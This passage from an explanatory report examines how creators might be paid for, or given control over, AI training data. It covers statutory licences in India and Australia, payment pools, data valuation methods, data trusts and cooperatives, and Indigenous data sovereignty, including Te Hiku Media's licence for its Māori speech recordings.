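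Technology companies and publishers both have reservations about extending licences by law. AIIA (2025), which represents Australian technology companies, supports voluntary deals and opposes the alternatives as inflexible and likely to deter investment. Publishers expect these alternatives to lower the price of a licence.

### India's compulsory licence

India has made the most far-reaching proposal. In December 2025 a working paper from its industry ministry proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access. Rightholders could not refuse, but they would be entitled to payment. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a share of the developer's revenue, and developers would owe nothing until they sold a product. A single non-profit body made up of collecting societies would collect the money and distribute it, including to non-members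 who registered their works.

The Indian scheme resembles the American pesticide law, under which Monsanto could not stop a rival from relying on its test data but could claim payment. Developers would pay one body a single rate, so they would not have to find each owner.

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and wanted an exception that required no payment. In February 2026 it urged the government not to displace private deals. Rightholders objected that they would lose control of their work. The government had not moved forward with the licence by November, according to the Digital Creators Coalition's open letter to Australia's prime minister (2026). The coalition represents creative industries and opposes all such licences, but it admits that the US government and the technology sector helped to block India's.

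### Australia changes course

Australia has neither fair use nor an exception for text and data mining, so a company that copies protected work there to train a model normally needs a licence. In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a mining exception because it would let developers use creators' work free and without permission (*Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*). *Copyright and AI* (Milicevic and Giles, 2025) lists the options her department considered instead: private deals, a statutory licence, and licensing through a collecting society.

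AI companies then offered the government investment in return for a copyright exception. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Anthropic and others were promising data centres worth tens of billions of dollars, and that the governing Labor party was split. The companies also offered annual payments into a fund for creators, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*. News Corp's Australian chairman and the head of the Copyright Agency rejected the fund.

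Two days after Stanciuc's report, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to settle the matter by promising that no company would train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). He said this included control over the price, and called anything less theft.

On 15 September, independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential government papers titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. Under the first, a developer that had signed enough deals with rights companies could train on any other Australian work whose owners had not "digitally protected" it. Under the second, a developer could sign with collecting societies, whose licences would also cover non-members in the same industry.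 Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) also mentions a central fund that developers would pay into.

Under the option based on a minimum number of deals, a newspaper group that signs a deal gets a fee, and its signature helps the developer qualify to copy a freelance illustrator's website without paying her. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's spokeswoman on legal affairs, called the plan a mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". That description is fair for the illustrator's position but not for the newspaper's, because the newspaper gets paid.

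In the same week, an OpenAI executive reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia until the country had dealt with its "copyright barriers". Anthropic signed a lease in a planned A$32 billion data centre complex in Queensland, where it expects to run its models but, unless the law changes, not train them. Dean Ormston, who heads APRA AMCOS, accused the companies of pressing governments to remove the obligation to pay "one country at a time". His accusation has some basis, since the companies made much the same argument in Britain and the United States.

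In October the News Media Alliance (2026) and more than 50 other organisations wrote to Albanese that the plans broke rules in several treaties, including the three-step test. The Digital Creators Coalition added that a fund only for Australians would violate a trade agreement that requires Australia to treat American rightholders equally. That objection is hard to avoid, because most of the money would go abroad if the fund paid everyone, while paying only Australians would let developers take foreign work for nothing.

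Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, warned in November that the country could become a "tax haven" for AI companies. He thought foreign rightholders might challenge the law under the constitution, which lets parliament acquire property only on just terms. In 1993 the High Court held that a law allowing people to tape music at home had not acquired anyone's property, since it gave that freedom to the general public. A permission that only approved AI companies could use is easier to call an acquisition, so his warning of a challenge is credible. Sims wants companies to negotiate, and notes that supermarkets deal with far more suppliers than AI companies would need to. That holds if AI companies negotiate only with rightholders such as newspapers and record labels, but not if they must also negotiate with everyone who has a blog.

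On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply, but didn't explain how to do this. Four days earlier, the law firm Shine had begun investigating a class action against OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, notes that the two are in tension because a payment scheme lets training go ahead for a price, while the plaintiffs would argue that training needed consent. The government hadn't chosen an option by early December, and Bansal expects a draft law in early 2027.

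The advocacy group Good Ancestors has proposed something closer to a tax. *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia*, by the group's chief executive in The Strategist, describes a permit that companies would buy to train in Australia, with the fee going into general revenue. Australian rightholders could opt out, and a separate fund would support creators. The government would not need to work out whose work had gone into a model, but the size of the fund would depend on the next budget. Parliament would also have to draft the law carefully, because the 1993 ruling struck down a royalty on blank tapes as a tax that parliament had not properly passed.

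### Sharing out a billion dollars

If AI developers together earned $100 billion a year and had to pay 1 per cent of it into a pool, the pool would receive $1 billion a year. Each person's payment would depend on who was eligible and how the money was divided.

| Who shares $1 billion | A 100,000-word book | A 500-word web page |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 books only | $2,000 | Nothing |
| 3 billion web pages only | Nothing | 33 cents |
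| All of these, equally per work | 33 cents | 33 cents |
| 10 trillion tokens, by length | $13.50 | 7 cents |

The last row uses the amount of text that OpenAI and Anthropic each report as a minimum. The author of a long novel and a blogger would both find the payment insulting, but this is the most literal way to pay everyone for what they supplied.

Finding many of the owners would cost more than they would be paid. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement expects to spend about $15 million, or $31 for each book on the list. Even if the pool sent one payment to each of Common Crawl's 40.8 million hosts, the average payment would be about $25. So a pool would probably pay authors, publishers and musicians, whom collecting societies already know, and pay nothing below a set minimum. A blogger with a thousand pages would earn $333 a year and might be worth finding. The rest of the money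 could support shared projects such as Wikipedia, or the hosting of old forums.

A higher rate would help, but not enough to change this. At 10 per cent of revenue, a web page would earn $3.33. Payments depend much more on who shares the pool, and the people who decide that will mostly hear from organised publishers.

### What is one work worth to a model?

Paying for each work according to how much it improved the model would be fairer. The obvious way to measure this is to train the model with and without the work and compare the results. This is impossible for a frontier model trained on billions of documents, and even if it were possible, it would produce strange valuations.

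Suppose two newspapers report the same flood, and a chatbot is worth $100 if it trained on either article or both, and $90 if it trained on neither. Removing one article doesn't change the chatbot's value, so by that test each is worth nothing, although together they add $10. The economist Lloyd Shapley solved this kind of problem in 1953. His method averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could arrive. The first article to arrive adds $10 and the second adds nothing, so each is worth $5 on average. In 2019 the computer scientists Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed valuing training data this way. The exact calculation requires the value of every possible combination of works. Three articles make eight combinations and 30 make more than a billion, so researchers have to estimate the values.

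Influence functions take less computation than retraining. They estimate how much more or less likely a given answer would become if one passage counted slightly more in training. Anthropic researchers applied them in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion weights and found that most answers drew on a great many passages, with no small group dominating. Other researchers have checked such estimates by retraining neural networks with data removed, and the estimates often didn't match the results. Paying people based on these estimates would also give them a reason to write pages that score well.

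In 2025 Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data within seconds. It can do this because Ai2 publishes the data. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the words from that page, and a songwriter whose style the model has learned may find no match.

Researchers can measure the value of whole categories of text much better than that of individual works, as the Norwegian experiments with copyrighted books and newspapers and Kandpal's with open text showed. But the measured value depends on the test. Personal blogs look valuable to a developer building a chatbot with common sense and nearly worthless to one building a legal assistant.

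Current methods could therefore help a tribunal divide a pool of payments between books, news and the open web, but they can't set a price for a single page used to train a frontier model. A collecting society could divide each category's share by length, sales or readership, as it does for other uses.

### Does payment make up for the lack of consent?

Governments already let people use some creative work without the owner's permission. Since 1909, anyone in the United States has been able to record a cover of a published song by paying the songwriter a set fee. Most songwriters want the fee more than the power to refuse. If a translator's main complaint about training is that she earned nothing from it, fair payment would address most of that complaint. Payment also seems better for her than a right to refuse, which would earn her nothing because developers can do without her work.

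The settlement with Anthropic offers some evidence for this. The administrator wrote to potential owners of nearly all the books. Each could leave the settlement and sue separately, but only 350 did so in time. However, the copying had already happened by then, and most authors were choosing between $3,000 and a lawsuit they couldn't afford.

The News Media Alliance and its allies answer that control is fundamental to copyright, and that people who can't refuse to license their work can't get a fair price. The history of cover versions supports them. Congress set the fee for these at two cents a copy in 1909 and left it there until 1978, while consumer prices rose about sevenfold. A developer that is certain of getting the work has little reason to offer more than the law requires. Parliaments can partly meet this objection about price by having an independent tribunal review the rate often.

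Payment with no right to refuse can't meet the objection of someone who doesn't want to sell. A novelist may think that chatbots damage literature, and a photographer may not want her pictures to help build surveillance software. For them, the payment is like the price Susette Kelo received for a house she didn't want to sell. A legislature can override them if it has a strong enough public reason. The taking would then be authorised and compensated, but they would not have consented. In Australia, overriding them would also break Albanese's July promise that artists would control the use and price of their work. An opt-out would cost developers little, but it would leave the choice only with people who know about it.

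Payment helps least when the complaint isn't about copyright. Paying royalties to a forum's owner doesn't give the mother a say in who holds her daughter's medical history, and the fishermen's song has no owner to pay. The parents on the forum might want the money to keep it running, or might want companies to leave it alone, but none of these schemes gives them a way to decide.

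## Could trusts or communities govern training data collectively?

The parents who posted on a forum about their premature babies could decide together only if someone had authority to act for all of them. English law has had a device for this, the trust, since the fourteenth century. Landowners who left on crusade transferred their land to someone who promised to look after it, but some of these caretakers refused to return it when the owners came home. The ordinary courts offered no remedy, so a separate court began enforcing these promises. In 2019, *Bottom-up data Trusts*, by the legal scholar Delacroix and the computer scientist Lawrence, proposed using trusts for personal data.

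### How a data trust works

Suppose the forum's parents set one up:

1. *Settlors.* Each parent signs the trust's terms and hands over certain rights. These could include copyright in her posts and, as far as the law allows, her GDPR rights to see, move and erase her personal data. The terms might let hospitals use the posts for research and forbid anyone to train a general chatbot on them.
2. *Trustees.* Independent trustees hold the rights. They negotiate with hospitals and developers, refuse requests that the terms don't allow, and go to court if necessary.
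3. *Beneficiaries.* The trustees act for the parents, or for anyone else the terms name. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that people might entrust their genetic data for their children's benefit. The mother could likewise name her daughter, who never posted anything.
4. *Loyalty.* The trustees may draw a salary, but they may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. An ordinary company holding the posts would mainly have to take reasonable care of them.
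5. *Breach.* If a trustee licenses the posts to a company she owns shares in, the parents can sue. She then has to show that she acted loyally, prudently and impartially. A court can replace her and make her repay the loss or hand over her profit.

The American law professor Jack Balkin wanted to put a lighter version of these duties on the technology companies themselves. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company can't be loyal to the people whose data it holds while trying to earn as much as possible from that data for its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

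Some lawyers doubt that a data trust is possible. A report commissioned in 2019 by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, argued that data isn't property and so can't be held in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trustees hold rights, not things. For example, a solicitor who keeps a client's money in a bank account holds only a right to be paid by the bank, and nobody doubts that she holds that right in trust. Their answer seems right, but it also means that the value of a data trust is limited to the value of the rights people put into it.

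### Cooperatives, unions and intermediaries

People can also organise in ways that don't involve trustees.

| Body | Who decides | What it owes people | What it bargains with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Independent trustees, under agreed terms | Undivided loyalty | Pooled rights |
| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | Duties mainly to the cooperative as a whole | Data its members contribute |
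| Union | Elected officers | Fair representation | The threat of a strike |
| EU data intermediary | Each person or company sharing data | Neutrality, and care for individuals' interests | Nothing; it connects the two sides |

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, collected data from ride-hailing drivers to help them earn more. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA lets members choose which medical studies may use their health data. Both relied on people collecting new data, which makes them a poor model for governing text that crawlers have already copied.

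A union's power doesn't depend on copyright, because its members can stop working. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI in scriptwriting. They did not win a ban on training, though their contract leaves the union free to argue that training on their scripts is unlawful. Bloggers and forum users can't put the same pressure on AI companies, because they have no employer to strike against.

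The EU's 2022 Data Governance Act created rules for data intermediaries, which connect people who have data with people who want it. An intermediary may charge for this, but it can't sell the data or build its own products from it. It must also run the service through a separate company, so that its other businesses don't influence the service.

### What people have tried

The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran three data trust pilots with British government money between December 2018 and March 2019. One concerned data for fighting the illegal wildlife trade, another food waste, and the third parking, electric car charging and heating in Greenwich. The ODI found plenty of interest, and the wildlife pilot suggested that trustees could help when researchers who collect data and developers who want to use it have different aims. But the pilots produced designs and reports, and the ODI's chief executive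 soon asked for money to take them further. The ODI's data trusts also "are not legal trusts", so beneficiaries would not automatically have the remedies that Delacroix and Lawrence rely on.

Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal led to the Data Trusts Initiative, which chose its first pilots in 2022. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) describes three pilots, one for the fishing town of Brixham in Devon, one for a study of babies born in Scotland, and one for general practice. Their work was mostly preparatory. In July 2023 the Scottish project was still publishing on how data trusts might work in health research, according to the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs*.

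*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute, 2021) surveyed 45 people working on such projects and found that the projects could do many of the things people expect of a data trust, but struggled to do all of them.

The EU's intermediaries have also fallen short, with only 27 registered by late 2025 when the European Commission had expected 100 to 150. Slow governments were partly responsible, and six still hadn't told the Commission which authority would supervise intermediaries. Providers also complained about the cost of operating through a separate company and about rules that stop them from enriching data or analysing it across sectors. The Commission's register lists 33 providers, 12 of them French and ten Dutch. Judging by their names, several handle health, property or city data, and none obviously exists to license writers'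 work to AI developers.

To fix this, the Commission proposes making the scheme voluntary and no longer requiring a separate company. It admits that this could weaken oversight and users' trust, but expects little harm while the market is so small. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this wider reform shifts control towards companies that hold data, at the expense of individual rights. The member states agreed their position on the Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In the European Parliament, a dispute within the largest party group had at one point halted the talks (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*).

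Collecting societies have gone further in licensing AI training. In September 2025 the Swedish songwriters' society Stim began offering developers a licence to train on its members' songs, and Songfox, a Stockholm start-up, was the first to take it. The RSL Collective, which is behind Really Simple Licensing, wants to offer websites similar collective licensing. These are the closest existing bodies to a data trust for copyright. Stim found a buyer for a collective training licence, but a small start-up that wants to operate openly is much easier to sign up than a large developer such as OpenAI.

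### Trustees can't use rights their members never had

According to the Data Trusts Initiative, a data trust is possible only if people have rights over data that trustees can hold. If 100,000 photographers with 5,000 pictures each formed a trust, their 500 million pictures would make up a large part of a dataset of a billion or more. The trustees' power would still depend on where the developer copied the pictures.

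| Place of copying | What the trustees could do |
|---|---|
| United States, if training is fair use | Sell access to unpublished pictures, but not stop copying from open pages |
| United States, if it is not | Refuse, license or sue |
| EU | Opt out for everyone and sell licences, but not stop scientific research by universities |
| United Kingdom | Refuse or license commercial training there, but not training abroad |
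| Japan and Singapore | Very little |

Pooling in a trust gives photographers influence they lack individually, but it can't give them a right to refuse training where the law doesn't. A developer that can choose where to train can therefore avoid most of the trust's demands.

Rights over personal data have different gaps. The GDPR's right to move data applies only when a company relies on consent or a contract, and developers who scrape the web mostly rely on legitimate interests. Under that ground, a company can also refuse to erase data if it has overriding reasons to keep it. Delacroix and Lawrence add that the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to bring complaints for them, but doesn't provide for delegating the rights to see, move or erase their data. They thought legislators would have to change this. The unconditional right to object that the Commission proposed in the Digital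 Omnibus would be the most useful right for a trust to hold, if members could delegate it.

Trustees could gain power by controlling access. If they ran the parents' forum themselves, they could require visitors to open an account and accept terms that forbid training, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A court might enforce those terms even where training is fair use. But parents searching the web for help would no longer find the posts.

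Competition law may also limit collective bargaining, because it can treat independent sellers who jointly refuse to deal, or agree on a price, as a cartel. The two largest American songwriters' societies have operated under court decrees since 1941 for this reason. A trust of photographers might need an exemption, or terms that let members make their own deals.

### Few members, divided members and funders

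Delacroix and Lawrence expected that few people would join data trusts. They cite a study in which some large organisations said nobody had ever asked to see the data held about them, although people had had that right for more than fifteen years. If only people who already follow data policy join, the trust helps those who need it least. As one solution, they consider placing everyone in a publicly funded trust by default, as some countries do with pensions, and frequently reminding people that they can leave or switch.

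A default trust would enrol people through their silence, the same weak basis on which developers claim implied consent. But default membership is considerably easier to defend because a trustee has to act for the people who stayed silent and answer to a court, whereas a developer acts for itself. This holds only if the trustees can't sell anything before members have had notice and time to leave.

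Members will also disagree. Some parents may want a developer's money to keep the forum running, and others may want no company to touch it. Trustees must be impartial, but impartiality doesn't tell them which group to side with. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, which draws on the ODI pilots, argues that trusts may be most valuable where people disagree, and that how a trust makes decisions is crucial to its legitimacy. Delacroix and Lawrence would let dissatisfied members move to another trust. This suits photographers, who can take their pictures with them, but a forum thread is harder to divide because it contains ten parents' replies to one another. It seems fairest to let members vote on licences and let each keep her own posts out.

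Whoever pays for a trust can influence it. The British government funded the ODI pilots under a policy meant to open up data for AI, which isn't the aim most writers would choose. In a true trust, the duty of loyalty stops trustees from putting a funder first, but a funder can still decide which trusts exist and when the money ends. The Commission estimates the fixed costs of an intermediary at about 250,000 euros a year. If a pool paid 33 cents for a web page, a trust would need roughly three quarters of a million pages to cover that, so small trusts would need an outside funder. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the public should pay trustees, as it pays doctors in many countries. Legislators could also set aside part of any statutory licence fee for trustees' costs, so that trustees wouldn't have to ask developers for money.

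### Knowledge that no individual owns

A trust for the Hungarian fishermen's song would have nothing to hold, because the copyright has expired and nobody in the village ever owned the song alone. Indigenous peoples have developed the fullest answer to this problem, called Indigenous data sovereignty. *Decolonisation, Global Data Law, and Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2022) quotes a 2016 definition of it as the right to own, control, access and possess data that derive from a people and concern its members, knowledge, customs or territories. *AI Reflections* (2025), from Indigenous Initiatives at the University of British Columbia, likewise includes data collected from Indigenous land.

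This conflicts with the usual aim of open data, which is to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, or FAIR. An archive that puts old recordings online in a standard format, free for anyone to reuse, does well by that measure and is ideal for a crawler. Indigenous researchers therefore added the CARE principles:

- *Collective benefit.* The people the data come from should gain from their use.
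- *Authority to control.* They should decide how others use the data and how the data represent them.
- *Responsibility.* Those who use the data should show openly how this supports the people's self-determination.
- *Ethics.* The people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

An archive can follow both sets of principles, for example by publishing a catalogue of its recordings and asking the community before it lets anyone download them. CARE matters most when outsiders mean well. During the pandemic, journalists, researchers and charities reused sensitive Covid-19 data about Indigenous Americans without consent, assuming that publicity would help. But the principles aren't binding unless an archive, university or research funder makes them a condition of access, and a developer that scrapes the open web never has to accept that condition.

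International law has a related standard called free, prior and informed consent. *Free* means without pressure, *prior* means before anything happens, and *informed* means that people understand what they are agreeing to, which most of the chiefs who signed the Māori text at Waitangi did not. The UN's 2007 declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights applies this standard to decisions that affect them, and says that states should provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without such consent. The declaration isn't a treaty, so no one can sue a developer for breaking it. At an event that Spotted Elk covered for the news site ICT, panellists urged Indigenous nations to invoke the standard in negotiations over AI. An opt-out can't meet the standard, because developers start taking the data before they have asked anyone.

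### Te Hiku Media's recordings

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes. In 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people read Māori phrases aloud, recording more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that it says transcribes Māori with 92 per cent accuracy.

Te Hiku kept its recordings of Māori speech and issued a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It regards itself as the data's guardian, not their owner. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask, and the use must benefit Māori. When an American company offered $45 an hour for recorded Māori speech, Te Hiku refused. At that price its whole collection would have sold for about $14,000. Mongabay's *How can Indigenous knowledge reshape AI development* describes a study that applies kaitiakitanga and the Navajo idea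 of *hózhó*, or harmony, to AI more widely, because both stress collective responsibility and reciprocity.

Prehn, Carlson and colleagues, who are Indigenous Australian scholars, argue that Indigenous peoples must govern AI systems as well as data to benefit fairly. Te Hiku does both, since it built the software too. But its licence works because it had the recordings first and didn't publish them, so anyone who wants them must accept its terms. The licence could not stop OpenAI from training Whisper, a speech model released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the internet, more than four times what the competition had collected.

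Biodiversity law offers a way to reach people who never sign a licence. Under the 2010 Nagoya Protocol, a company that wants a plant's genetic material, or a people's knowledge of how to use it, may need consent first and must agree to share the benefits. *Preventing AI Extractivism* (Schulz and Loewen-Colón, 2026) argues for combining this system with Indigenous data justice to govern data for AI.

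A country can refuse to let a company collect a plant that grows there, but a crawler can copy a song from anywhere. Biodiversity negotiators faced the same difficulty when laboratories began publishing genetic sequences in open databases. In 2024 they agreed that large companies using such sequences should contribute to a fund, at an indicative rate of 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue. At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities. Companies can decline to pay unless their own country makes them, but the fund is still a precedent for sharing the gains from data that anyone can download.

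### Who may speak for a community?

Te Hiku's five tribes can make decisions about the recordings they collected, but they can't speak for every Māori speaker. One who lives in Auckland may be glad that Whisper understands her language. A federally recognised American tribe has a government, but its members may dispute what that government decides, and several tribes may sing the same song. The villages around Lake Balaton have mayors, but residents didn't elect them to manage folk music.

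Uncertainty about who represents a community helps developers, who can look for whichever representative is most willing to sign, or use the uncertainty as an excuse to ask nobody. Australian courts don't accept that excuse for land. Since *Mabo*, they have used a group's own laws and customs to determine who holds native title, even when neighbouring groups disagree. This takes years, which is reasonable for a territory but unworkable if it has to be done for each song in an archive.

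A community's authority is easier to accept when it is narrow. People who sang for a collection, or their descendants, could make decisions about that collection, and the agreement could leave time for others to object. Outsiders should not design these rules alone. According to Mongabay (2026), one study describes the governance it proposes as theoretical until communities have validated, criticised or refined it.

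### What happens to existing copies

Delacroix and Lawrence thought that a trust needs the power to withdraw data from anyone who misuses them. For training data, withdrawal works only for stored datasets and future models, since no developer will retrain a current model for one forum. Trustees with an enforceable right could instead ask for compensation for past use, such as money for the forum or free use of the model for the hospitals that treat premature babies.

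Communities have less to bargain with over old material. In 1890 an American anthropologist recorded members of the Passamaquoddy tribe in Maine on wax cylinders, which later went to the Library of Congress. More than a century later the library worked with the tribe to put some of the recordings online, with labels that explain in the tribe's own terms who the songs belong to and how listeners should treat them. Visitors can choose to respect the labels, but the labels don't change copyright law, and a developer's cleaning software may strip them out as it does copyright notices.
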